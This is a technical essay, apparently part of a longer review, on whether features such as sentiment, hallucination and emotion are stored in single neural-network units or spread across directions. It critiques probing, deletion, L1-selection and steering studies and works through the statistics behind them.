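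The studies also label errors differently. Vaddi and Vaddi labeled one answer per question by string matching, whereas Gao and colleagues trained on questions the model always got right or always got wrong. When a question has few possible answers, a single correct response may be a lucky guess. If a model knows the answers to half of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, a third of its correct answers are guesses, and even a detector that identifies every guess perfectly has an AUROC of only 0.83 for predicting errors.

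A smaller difference is that Vaddi and Vaddi multiplied each neuron's activation by the length of its output vector without dividing by the layer's total output, so their features grow whenever a layer is more active overall. Another is the size of their test sets, which had between 26 and 264 examples. With 26 examples, the 95% margin of error on an AUROC near 0.5 is about ±0.23.

Probes can also rely on features of the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, separate what a hidden state reveals about the question from what it reveals about the model's knowledge. If a model is weak at history, a probe can predict its errors by detecting history questions. It can also use the question's format, since a guess is more likely to be right with two choices than with an open answer. Seo and colleagues found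 that such shortcuts account for much of the reported performance of existing detectors and fail on other datasets. A probe that had learned which TriviaQA topics are hard would do well on TriviaQA but be of little use on financial sentences.

These confounds may not explain all of the domain dependence. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used paired examples of factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets, which avoids differences in how a model generates its own text. The average difference between the two classes pointed in orthogonal directions for different datasets, so the main signal in one did not help in another. However, the datasets covered dialogue as well as questions, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the directions depend on the type of hallucination.

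The two H-neuron studies are therefore compatible if the neurons track something specific to recalling facts, such as answering without knowing. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, a replication by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), supports this narrower reading. It found AUROC between 0.626 and 0.868 for every transfer among TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, although some thresholds failed completely. Gao and colleagues' claim that the neurons capture general patterns of hallucination needs to be limited to recalling facts. But the six-domain study hasn't shown that the same kind of factual error involves different neurons in law and in science.

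### Emotion neurons across languages

Changing the language can keep the task and answer format the same, which removes two of these confounds. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) trained XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, to classify emotions in English text, then recorded the activations of 768 units in its second-to-last layer on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian sentences. They called a unit "polyglot" if its average activation for some emotion exceeded 0.5 in all four languages, and "monolingual" if it exceeded 0.5 in only one.

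About 15% of the emotion-sensitive units were polyglot and 35% monolingual. Before comparing languages, Singh and colleagues rescaled each unit's activations to the same mean and spread in every language. This removes the kind of shift that would make a fixed threshold fail, so the test is closer to refitted transfer. The percentages also depend on the cut-off of 0.5, since a unit at 0.6 in three languages and 0.4 in the fourth isn't polyglot. The network classified emotions poorly in these languages, with an average F1 between 0.35 and 0.44 over six labels, and these errors may have made some units look monolingual.

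In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) studied four models that take speech as input, using recordings in 12 languages. For each of eight of these languages, they selected the 0.5% of neurons that most favoured each emotion. They compared the sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. The similarity was mostly below 0.10, meaning that two sets usually shared less than about 18% of their neurons. This overlap is small but far above chance, since random sets of this size would have a similarity of about 0.0025.

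The sets nevertheless worked across languages. Zhao and colleagues zeroed the neurons selected for one emotion and measured how much more this harmed recognition of that emotion than zeroing the neurons selected for other emotions did. In the model Kimi-Audio, neurons chosen on English speech had an average effect of 13.0 percentage points over the eight languages used for selection and 12.8 points over four others (French, German, Persian and Russian). Choosing neurons using combined evidence from all eight languages raised the effect on those four to 19.3 points. In Qwen2.5-Omni, however, the neurons chosen on Polish had almost no effect, even on the languages used for selection.

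Low overlap between sets of neurons is weak evidence against transfer. If many neurons respond to anger to a similar degree, small differences between recordings determine which ones make the top 0.5%, and two different selections can both work in a third language. Each language also came from a single collection of recordings, so it is uncertain which differences are due to language. Zhao and colleagues found that similarity between activation patterns corresponded to whether speech was acted or natural at least as closely as to how related the languages were.

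### What success and failure rule out

Successful transfer to new data rules out explanations that depend on peculiarities of the first dataset, such as its formatting or a recurring film title, but the unit could still depend on a surface cue that both datasets share. In reviews, the obvious cue is evaluative words. "Great" and "awful" mean much the same in reviews of films, hammocks and restaurants, so a unit that only added up such words would transfer among all of them without representing the reviewer's verdict.

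The sentiment neuron outperforms a bag-of-words model, so it probably does more than count words, but Donnelly and Roegiest's error analysis suggests that the network depends heavily on evaluative words. The final-state and averaged-state probes shared 30–40% of their errors, and many of those Donnelly and Roegiest inspected were sentences that expressed sentiment indirectly. One likens a film to the result of putting Orwell, Kafka, George Lucas and others in a blender. Testing on more film reviews would do little to show how much the network relies on evaluative words. Texts whose words and verdict disagree, such as "Not bad at all", would be more useful, as would opinions expressed without any evaluative word.

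The way a unit fails a transfer test determines what the failure rules out. If accuracy drops sharply but AUROC stays high, the unit still orders the texts correctly and only its threshold is wrong. An AUROC near 0.5 rules out the claim that the unit detects the property everywhere, if the new dataset's labels measure the same property. An AUROC far below 0.5 is more informative, because the unit still predicts the new labels, but with the opposite sign. If the labels are sound, the unit must be tracking something else whose correlation with the property changes sign between the two datasets.

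Even a clear failure in a new domain doesn't establish what the unit does in its original domain, because tracking the writer's opinion is of little use to a network processing a text such as a recipe.

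## Whether other units carry the same information

Radford and colleagues wrote that a "single scalar" holds almost all of the network's sentiment information because, on IMDB, all 4,096 units together beat the sentiment neuron by only 0.58 percentage points. Three different claims are easy to confuse here:

- The unit is *sufficient* if a classifier that reads only this unit does about as well as one that reads every unit.
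- The unit is *necessary* if accuracy drops when a researcher deletes it from the classifier's inputs and refits the classifier to the rest.
- The unit is the *only location* of the information if the refitted classifier does no better than chance.

Two units that always have identical values may each be sufficient, but neither is necessary. If five neurons each detect a different kind of athlete, all five are necessary for recognising athletes, but none is sufficient on its own. The 0.58-point gap is evidence only of sufficiency, and the other two claims require a deletion test.

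### Deleting the sentiment neuron from the probe

Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the logistic regression probe on the 4,095 units other than the sentiment neuron. The network itself still ran with the neuron in place.

| Dataset | All 4,096 units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| MR | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| CR | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
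| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three datasets and had no effect on SST. On all four, the remaining units together were more accurate than the neuron alone, even on IMDB, where it does best. The neuron is therefore close to sufficient on IMDB but barely necessary on any of the datasets, and other units clearly carry the information too.

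The IMDB row also shows how much the information in the sentiment neuron and the other units overlaps. The full probe is 42.3 points above the 50% expected from guessing. It loses 0.5 of those points without the sentiment neuron and 0.8 without the other units, so about 41 points can come from either source. This split is rough because accuracies aren't strictly additive.

The SST test set has fewer than 2,000 sentences, so a gain of 0.11 points means about two more sentences classified correctly. That is too few to support Donnelly and Roegiest's interpretation of the result as a sign that the neuron can hinder a classifier.

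Donnelly and Roegiest also deleted each of the other units in turn, training a new classifier each time. The best reached 92.15% on SST, classifying about seven more sentences correctly than the full probe. The unit deleted in that case was only slightly better than chance by itself. They conclude that some units reduce accuracy. Luck is at least as good an explanation, because the best of 4,096 retrained classifiers can easily get a few more sentences right. Deleting several of the supposedly harmful units together did not substantially improve accuracy.

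Donnelly and Roegiest trained a classifier on each unit alone. Many units predicted sentiment poorly, but some did about as well as the sentiment neuron. The paper shows these scores only in a plot, and doesn't say how many units did this well or whether they make the same mistakes as the sentiment neuron. From the plot alone, a reader can't tell a near-copy of the sentiment neuron from a unit that picks up sentiment from different cues.

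### One unit against a hundred

Another test compares the sentiment neuron with groups of units. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted units from the SST probe cumulatively, from the highest weight to the lowest. Accuracy fell to the level of the sentiment neuron alone when about 100 units were left, and then dropped steeply.

They infer that it takes at least 100 units to rival the sentiment neuron. That can't be right in general, since they had already found single units that do so. It's also unclear which units were left at the end. If the ranking ignored the sign of the weights, the last 100 units had the weights closest to zero in the full probe, and it's remarkable that these units did so well. If it took the sign into account, the last 100 had the most negative weights, and a large negative weight is as useful to a probe as a large positive one.

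The other test doesn't have this problem. Donnelly and Roegiest drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. The accuracies roughly followed a normal distribution, with the sentiment neuron's 88.52% in the lower tail, so most of the random sets beat it. A random set of 100 of the 4,096 units has a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment neuron, so we would expect about 24 of the 1,000 sets to include it, too few to explain the result.

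### Pooling weak units

A hundred mediocre units can match one excellent unit because averaging cancels some of their errors. It cancels more when the units make their errors on different texts.

Suppose n units each have separation d′ and the same standard deviation σ within each class. "Noise" here means the variation among texts of the same class, and the noise correlation ρ is the correlation between two units within a class. It is positive if, for example, sarcastic complaints push both units in the positive direction. Averaging the units leaves the distance between the class means at d′σ, but changes the variance within a class to

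σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Dividing the distance by the new standard deviation gives the separation of the pool:

d′_pool = d′ · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

*The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) gives the square of this formula for neurons in the brain. The fraction under the square root is the number of independent units that would carry as much information as the pool.

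An accuracy of 88.5% corresponds to a d′ of 2.40. The table shows how accurate each of 100 equally good units must be for their average to reach that d′.

| Noise correlation ρ | 100 units are worth this many independent ones | Accuracy each unit needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 61.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 88.5% |

If noise were independent across units, a pool of units each barely better than chance would be enough. Even a noise correlation of 0.05 means each unit must be noticeably better, because the pool's separation cannot exceed d′/√ρ, where d′ is each unit's separation and ρ is the correlation, however many units it contains. In an example from Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, each neuron has a d′ of 1 and the noise correlation is 0.1, a typical value in the retina and cortex. A hundred of these neurons have a squared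 separation of about 9, compared with 100 if their noise were independent, and a thousand have only about 10.

The accuracy of the full probe suggests that the noise in the 2017 network is correlated too. If all 4,096 units were independent and 55% accurate, their pooled d′ would be about 15 and the probe would make almost no errors. The real probe got 91.76% on SST. With a correlation of 0.05 and units that are 61.5% accurate, the formula predicts about 90%. Overfitting may also lower the real probe's accuracy, because it has 4,096 weights and only about 7,000 training sentences.

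Neuroscientists found the same pattern decades earlier. Single sensory neurons often detect a stimulus as well as a trained observer does, although the observer can pool many such neurons. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, explained that correlated noise limits the benefit of pooling. A single neuron can therefore nearly match the whole system even when many others carry the same information, and the narrow gap on IMDB may have the same cause.

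The formula unrealistically assumes that all units are identical and every pair is equally correlated. If units are independent but differ in quality, the squared separation of an ideally weighted probe is the sum of the units' squared separations. Six units with 69% accuracy and 94 useless ones would therefore do as well as 100 units with 55% accuracy. The random sets may also succeed because of a few strong units. If 28 other units in the network each matched the sentiment neuron, half of all random sets of 100 would contain at least one of them.

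Correlated noise can even help a probe. Suppose one unit's activation is the sum of a sentiment signal and the review's length, and another unit's is the length alone. The second unit is useless by itself, but subtracting it from the first leaves only the sentiment signal. A unit with low accuracy may therefore still contribute to a probe.

### What the deletion tests refute

The tests show that units other than the sentiment neuron also carry sentiment information. Donnelly and Roegiest are right that the amount is meaningful, and right to reject the "single scalar" claim if it means that only one unit stores the information. If the claim means only that one number is enough to read off nearly all the sentiment a linear probe can find, it holds on IMDB, but on single sentences the neuron scores about three points below the probe.

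The tests are also consistent with the sentiment neuron being unusually strong, since it takes roughly 100 random units, or 2.4% of the network, to match it. If those units are equally good and have a noise correlation between 0 and 0.05, the sentiment neuron's d′ is four to ten times that of each one. The sentiment information is therefore not spread evenly across the network, but it is redundant, because many other units together have enough of it to replace the sentiment neuron in a classifier.

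### Why an L1 penalty picks one of several similar units

Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron using a probe with an L1 penalty. Such a probe selects few units even if the network spreads the information over many, so a short list of selected units is not evidence that no other units carry the information.

An L1-penalised regression can also choose between units almost arbitrarily. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, observe that when a group of inputs is highly correlated, the regression tends to select one and "does not care which one is selected". If the units are identical, the L1 penalty is the same whichever one gets the weight.

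Two real units are never exactly identical, so the L1 solution is normally unique, but small changes in the data can move the weight from one unit to the other. In a university lecture, *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net*, Kempe and Rosenberg (2019) simulate six inputs that are noisy copies of two hidden quantities, three copies of each. Copies of the same quantity have correlations of about 0.97, and the L1 weights among them look almost arbitrary.

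An L1 penalty can favor one unit over another because of its scale, even when both carry the same information. If unit B is always twice unit A, B needs only half the weight to make the same contribution, so the penalty selects B and drops A. Radford and colleagues squashed their features into the range from −1 to 1, but they don't mention rescaling them to an equal spread. A unit with the same sentiment information as the sentiment neuron but a tenth of its amplitude would need ten times the weight, so an L1 probe would drop it. The neuron's dominance in the fitted probe may therefore be partly due to its large amplitude.

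This problem affects which unit the penalty selects but doesn't change how well that unit classifies. Radford and colleagues got the 92.30% accuracy by applying a threshold to the neuron alone, so it would be the same however they had found the neuron. The arbitrary selection matters more when a study's main result is a list of neurons.

Zou and Hastie's remedy is the elastic net, which adds an L2 term to the L1 penalty. Highly correlated units then tend to enter or leave the probe together. The difference between two such units' weights has an upper bound proportional to √(2(1 − r)), where r is their correlation, so the difference approaches zero as r approaches 1. Keeping a whole group of correlated units can also improve accuracy, for the reason given by the pooling formula. Kempe and Rosenberg point out that the average of three independent measurements has a third of the variance of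 a single measurement.

### Five checks on the H-neurons

The H-neurons also come from an L1 probe. Gao and colleagues showed that they do better than the same number of random neurons, but about ten neurons picked at random from hundreds of thousands are a weak baseline. The comparison doesn't show whether other well-chosen neurons would do equally well.

Cavus and colleagues examined this in their 2026 replication. They propose five checks for any study that claims to have located a behaviour in a few neurons, and they applied them to H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. They searched for H-neurons separately on three question sets, TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. Where the last column gives three results, they are in that order.

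| Check | What to do | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | For each selected neuron, find its highest correlation, positive or negative, with any unselected neuron | More than about 30% of the selected neurons exceed 0.7 | 7 of 10, 8 of 8, 4 of 4 |
| Resampling | Repeat the selection at least five times on resampled training data and compare the selections | Mean Jaccard similarity below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
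| L1 against L2 | Refit with an L2 penalty and take equally many top-ranked neurons | Less than 50% overlap | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Intervention | Rescale the selected neurons while the model runs, then do the same to random neurons from the same layers | No effect beyond that of the random neurons | Small effect (TriviaQA only) |
| Other data and models | Repeat the search independently on other datasets and models | Mean Jaccard similarity near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

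Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. The selected neurons' highest correlations with left-out neurons ranged from 0.61 to 0.97. The probe could probably have used some of these left-out neurons instead with little loss, though Cavus and colleagues didn't test this by swapping them in.

Some correlation is to be expected between any two neurons that track the same label. If two neurons have the same separation d′ and noise correlation ρ, their correlation over both classes together is

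r = (ρ + d′²/4) / (1 + d′²/4)

With ρ = 0 and the sentiment neuron's d′ of 2.85, r is already 0.67. In the replication, the BioASQ probe was so accurate that the shared label alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.65, if no single neuron separates the classes better than the whole probe. The eight out of eight on BioASQ is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The same limit is only about 0.3 on TriviaQA and about 0.05 on NQ-Open, so most of the correlation there must come from noise that the neurons share. Calculating the correlations within each class would be a better check.

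The resampling results are mixed. A Jaccard similarity of 0.45 to 0.69 means that two selections of equal size share about 62% to 82% of their neurons. Two random selections from 348,160 neurons would share far fewer, so the probe's selections aren't random. But the resampled training sets have many examples in common, so selections from entirely new questions would probably overlap less.

The overlap between L1 and L2 looks worst, but it is also the least reliable check. An L2 penalty spreads weight across similar neurons, which can lower each one's rank, and the NQ-Open result covers only four neurons. Cavus and colleagues describe all their cut-offs as rules of thumb.

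Comparing datasets gives the clearest evidence of redundancy. The searches on TriviaQA and BioASQ found four neurons in common, those on TriviaQA and NQ-Open found one, and those on BioASQ and NQ-Open found none. Yet a probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so two sets with no neurons in common can detect many of the same errors. A few neurons do recur, including one in layer 16 that appeared in the searches on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and again in MedGemma, a medical version of the model.

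Cavus and colleagues conclude that H-neurons detect false answers, but that the signal isn't found only in them. The five checks don't include Donnelly and Roegiest's test, which is to delete the selected units from the inputs and refit the probe. Repeating this until accuracy drops would be a useful sixth check because it would measure how much of the signal lies elsewhere.

### Redundancy and function

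A defender of the sentiment neuron can accept all of this and still maintain that the neuron's function is to represent sentiment, because other units can share that function. Similarly, an aircraft that can fly on either of its two engines doesn't need the left one, but that engine still produces thrust.

*What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) provides evidence that recurrent networks can be redundant and still contain specialised neurons. It measured how sensitive individual LSTM neurons are to each label the network predicts. Dropping an arbitrary neuron had little effect on overall accuracy, but dropping neurons that specialised in a label significantly lowered accuracy on that label.

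In the 2017 network, redundancy might result from how the network uses the sentiment neuron. Each unit's gates take the previous hidden state as input, and that state includes the sentiment neuron. If the network uses this neuron to predict what comes next, other units will come to reflect sentiment because they respond to it. A probe on those units would classify reviews well without the sentiment neuron among its inputs, even though the information came through that neuron. The probe would also do well if the other units computed sentiment independently and the sentiment neuron only copied it from them. Removing the sentiment neuron from the probe can't distinguish these cases, because the network still uses that neuron to compute the other units' values.

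## Why a single unit rather than a direction across many units

A probe on the 2017 network's full state uses a direction, which is a weighted combination of all 4,096 units. A single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight. Very few possible directions lie close to a unit's axis, so when one unit does nearly as well as the full probe, the network may store sentiment along that axis. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what else varies in the network's state.

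### The rotation argument

Suppose that positive and negative texts differ only along one direction u, a vector of length 1, with separation d′. Suppose also that the noise within each class is equally large in every direction. Unit j then picks up only its own share of the difference:

d′ⱼ = d′ · |uⱼ|

The full probe's 91.76% accuracy on SST corresponds to a d′ of 2.78. If u points in a random direction, its entries have a typical size of 1/√4096, or 1/64. The largest of the 4,096 is about 3.76 times that, by the same calculation that gave the record of the luckiest unrelated unit. The best single unit would therefore have

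d′ ≈ 2.78 · 3.76 / 64 ≈ 0.16, so accuracy ≈ Φ(0.08) ≈ 53%

The sentiment neuron scored 88.52%, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.40. If noise is equal across units, the direction u would need an entry of about 0.86 for this neuron, which would put u within about 30 degrees of the neuron's axis. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost never that close to an axis.

### When the noise is unequal

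The assumption of equal noise is false for this network. If it held, squared separations would add up across units, and deleting the sentiment neuron from the probe would leave a squared separation of 2.78² − 2.40², enough for only 76% accuracy. When Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron, the remaining units reached 91.87%.

Unequal noise can make a single unit accurate even if the direction is random. Let σₛ be the standard deviation within a class along u, and σ the standard deviation in every other direction. Then

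d′ⱼ = d′ · |uⱼ|σₛ / √(uⱼ²σₛ² + σ²)

If σₛ is much larger than σ, the fraction is close to 1 even for a small uⱼ, because the little sentiment signal the unit receives still outweighs everything else it receives. For the best unit in a random basis to reach 88.5%, σₛ has to be about 29 times σ. The sentiment direction then accounts for about 17% of the variance within each class.

The table compares three hypothetical networks with the measurements on SST. The full probe has 91.76% accuracy in all of them, and the best unit in each of the last two matches the sentiment neuron by design.

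| | Random direction, equal noise | Direction near one unit, equal noise | Random direction with 17% of the variance | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unit (measured: sentiment neuron) | 53% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.52% |
| All units except that one | 91.7% | 76% | 91.8% | 91.87% |
| 100 random units | 59% | 54% | 91% | mostly above 88.52% |

The network with a dominant random direction fits the measurements best, although none of its units has a special relation to sentiment. The real network may still work differently, since a network with one dedicated sentiment unit, whose value many other units partly reflect, could produce the same figures. High accuracy, even combined with the deletion tests, therefore doesn't establish that sentiment is aligned with a single unit.

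Other evidence does favour alignment between the sentiment direction and a single unit. In a random direction, the largest entry typically exceeds the next largest by only about 7%, whereas the sentiment neuron stood out clearly in the fitted probes. The L1 penalty exaggerates such differences, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The clamped samples also favour alignment, because if the neuron had only a 0.06 share of a random direction, holding it fixed would barely move the state along that direction.

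Radford and colleagues also found that an L1 penalty did better than L2 when labels were scarce. An L2 penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector, which rotation doesn't change, so an L2 probe classifies equally well in any rotated basis. An L1 penalty depends on the basis, so its advantage suggests that the unit axes matter, though the comparison isn't about any one unit.

A direct control would use the real activations and make no assumption about noise. A researcher would record the 4,096 activations for every review, multiply each list by the same random rotation matrix, and search the 4,096 new coordinates for the best single-coordinate classifier. Repeating this with many rotations would show how accurate a single coordinate can be in a basis unrelated to the network's units. The neuron's 88.52% would be strong evidence that sentiment is aligned with one of those units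 if the best rotated coordinate usually scored about 60%, but almost no evidence if it usually scored 87%. Radford and colleagues report no such control, though it needs no new training and OpenAI has released the network's weights.

### What could align a feature with a unit

Radford and colleagues suggest that the elementwise gates of an LSTM "may encourage axis-aligned representations". For example, let s be the sentiment so far and n something that matters only briefly, such as whether the current word is plural. Suppose unit A holds s + n and unit B holds s − n. When the word ends, the network should keep s and discard n, but the forget gates can only multiply A by one number and B by another. Within each unit, this scales s and n by the same factor, so no setting removes n alone. If A holds s and B holds n instead, setting A's gate to 1 and B's to 0 keeps s and discards n.

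The network could work around this by computing a correction from its hidden state and adding it through the input gate, but that takes extra weights, and the correction has to be accurate every time. The gates therefore make it easier, but not necessary, to keep properties with different lifetimes in separate units.

Nonlinear functions applied to each unit separately have a similar effect. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the state, adjust the weights to match, and get the same predictions. A function such as tanh prevents this, because rotating a vector and then applying tanh to each coordinate gives a different result from applying tanh first. Researchers call a basis "privileged" when the architecture singles it out in this way.

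Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, consider ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. The signs of three neurons' inputs divide the input space into eight regions. ReLU leaves the all-positive region unchanged, shrinks the all-negative region to a point, flattens three regions onto planes, and collapses the last three onto lines. Only one neuron is active on each line, so it alone has to represent everything in that region. Klindt and colleagues therefore predicted that neurons that tend to be active alone would be easier to interpret, and they found such a correlation in an early layer of an image classifier.

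In the same layer, however, directions found by clustering the activations were more interpretable than the neurons. Klindt and colleagues measured interpretability by the similarity among the five images that most excite each neuron or direction. A gap also appeared in an untrained network, so some of it may come from the images rather than from what the classifier learned. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons, but many features evidently don't.

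Gates and nonlinearities can't be the whole explanation either. Radford and colleagues mention that word2vec, an early method for representing words as vectors, also has small sets of dimensions strongly associated with particular tasks. Word2vec has no gates, and its training loss depends only on dot products between vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. The training algorithm is one possible cause outside the architecture. Radford and colleagues used Adam, which scales each weight's update separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions.

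The usefulness of sentiment for predicting reviews doesn't by itself favour a single unit, since a network could use any direction equally well, but it matters in combination with the other causes. Sharing a unit harms predictions most when the property affects them throughout a text, as its language or a review's sentiment does. So if the gates make a dedicated unit useful, sentiment is a strong candidate for one. The 2017 experiments don't separate these causes. Doing so would require training networks on the same reviews with different architectures or training algorithms.

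### Adding up sentiment along a line

Some networks represent sentiment as a single number, but no one has shown that they keep it in a single unit. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and a plain recurrent network without gates, on each of three datasets (Yelp, IMDB and SST). Unlike the 2017 network, these networks were trained directly on sentiment labels.

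They began by looking for fixed points, states that hardly change when the network receives no input. Writing F for the network's update, they minimised

q = (1/N) · ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

over states h, where N is the number of units, starting from states that the network had visited while reading reviews. For each architecture they found about 500 approximate fixed points, lying along a curve that runs roughly parallel to the network's output weights. When they started a network at random from one of the states it had visited and gave it no input, it settled near a fixed point within a few steps.

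Near a fixed point, a linear approximation describes how a small disturbance develops. The disturbance splits into components called modes, and each step multiplies a mode by its eigenvalue λ. A mode falls to about 37% of its size after

τ = 1 / |ln|λ||

words. In an LSTM trained on Yelp, τ was about 1,000 for the slowest mode and about 100 for the next two. Yelp reviews average about 175 words. Over that length the slowest mode keeps 84% of its size and the next two keep 17%, while most of the others vanish quickly.

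The slowest mode points along the curve of fixed points. Words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" towards the other, and neutral words barely move it. The state stays where the last push left it, so the curve is called a line attractor. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly count positive and negative words. The accuracies are consistent with this conclusion. Their LSTM scored slightly lower than a bag-of-words model on IMDB (86.93% against 88.53%) and less than two points higher on Yelp.

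The evidence for the mechanism comes from linear approximation rather than from changing a running network's state along the line. The approximation was about 10% off at each step. These errors accumulated over a whole review, so the linearised network classified much worse than the real one. The line describes how the network adds up evidence, but it can't replace the network.

In these networks the first two or three principal components, the directions of greatest variance, accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state. With so few dominant directions, a unit's high accuracy is weak evidence that it is aligned with the sentiment line. Any unit with a sizeable component along that line would classify reviews well, and so would most coordinates after a random rotation. Yet individual units' activations look unreadable when plotted over a review. The 2017 network also has to predict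 spelling, grammar and product names, so sentiment probably accounts for a much smaller part of its variance. Its sentiment neuron might be a line attractor that happens to coincide with one axis, since a cell with a forget gate near 1, like a line attractor, keeps its value until new evidence arrives.

Counting positive and negative words can't handle "not bad", and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that networks use a further mechanism for negation. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) tested this in a gated recurrent network trained on a toy task, where "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" acted over four steps. The network still had a line attractor with a single slow mode. The effects of "not" and "extremely" were in other modes, which decayed within a few words. The network therefore stored total sentiment as one number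 but used several dimensions to compute it.

A single unit can hold the running total for a two-way label, but a network sorting texts into three unordered categories has to store at least two numbers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), summarising earlier results, reports that the attractors for N classes form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two classes and a triangle for three. Because SST and IMDB use two-way labels, they make single-unit solutions look more natural than they would be for most classifications.

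### A sentiment direction in transformers

Transformers can also represent sentiment along one direction that isn't close to any unit. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for such a direction in the residual streams of GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. They used template reviews in which only the adjective and the verb change, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or "horrible" and "hated", and extracted a direction in five ways:

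- the difference between the mean activations on positive and negative adjectives;
- the difference between the centres of two clusters, found without labels;
- the weights of a logistic regression;
- the first principal component;
- a direction trained to reverse the model's output when swapped between texts, a method called distributed alignment search.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of these directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.024. None of them was sparse, so each combined many coordinates of the residual stream.

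The explanation in terms of gates and nonlinearities would predict this. Layers read from the residual stream and write to it through weight matrices, so rotating the stream and the matrices together would leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. The stream has nothing comparable to an LSTM's forget gate, which acts on each coordinate separately. Feed-forward neurons do have their own nonlinearity, and the skill neurons found by Wang and colleagues are in the feed-forward layers.

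Tigges and colleagues tested whether the models use the direction by changing only the component along it. They took two reviews with opposite sentiment and replaced the state h of one with

h + ((h_other − h) · u) u

which copies the other review's sentiment value and leaves everything at right angles to u alone. On 460 pairs of SST phrases, the direction from distributed alignment search, fitted only to the template reviews, reversed the output of the larger network's smaller sibling, Pythia-1.4b, 53.5% of the time in the best layer. A random direction did so 0.6% of the time. The other four methods managed only 12% to 17%, despite pointing in similar directions. Allowing distributed alignment search two or three dimensions gave lower rates, 49.0% and 39.4%, so there was no sign that sentiment needed more than one.

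"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" also tests removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8b. On SST reviews that had at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Removing random directions lowered it by less than one point. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about three-quarters of its above-chance accuracy. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, so much of the sentiment information passed through tokens that have no sentiment of their own.

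Tigges and colleagues raise the possibility that they found the main component of several sentiment directions, each for a different task, so the result doesn't show that there is exactly one. They also warn that distributed alignment search can overfit or push the model into states that never occur in ordinary text. The removal test also used directions found by this method, so its comparison with random directions may overstate their importance.

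### Emotion concepts as directions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a much larger model and many more categories. They extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion and averaged its residual stream from the 50th token onwards. They subtracted the mean over all emotions from each average. They then removed the directions that explained half the variance on neutral text, because these seemed to add fluctuations unrelated to emotion.

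To test the effect of these directions, researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. For each of 35 emotions, they added the emotion's direction to the residual stream while the model processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across the 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the direction had predicted preferences beforehand.

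These directions respond to the emotion relevant at the current token and don't persistently record how any one character feels. This removes one reason to expect a dedicated unit, since a transformer doesn't need an LSTM-like cell to carry a value forward. The information could still be in a single unit or spread across many.

Researchers disagree about what such directions represent. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that studies of emotion circuits use texts with explicit emotion words, so the circuits may detect a word like "devastated" rather than the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues partly answer this objection with prompts that don't name the emotion, and with prompts that vary only a number, such as the dose of a painkiller someone has taken. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept that the directions influence what the model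 writes, but argue that they are better described as representations of emotion concepts than as functional emotions. Neither objection depends on whether the representation occupies one unit or many.

### Learning a new set of units

If features point along directions that match no unit, a researcher can try to learn a basis that matches them better. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations x as a few active features. Its latents are

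f = g(W(x − b₀) + b₁)

where W, b₀ and b₁ are learned and g is usually ReLU. Each latent therefore reads one direction and stays at zero until the signal along it is strong enough. It is a single-unit classifier in a new basis, chosen without labels, and there are usually several times as many latents as coordinates in x.

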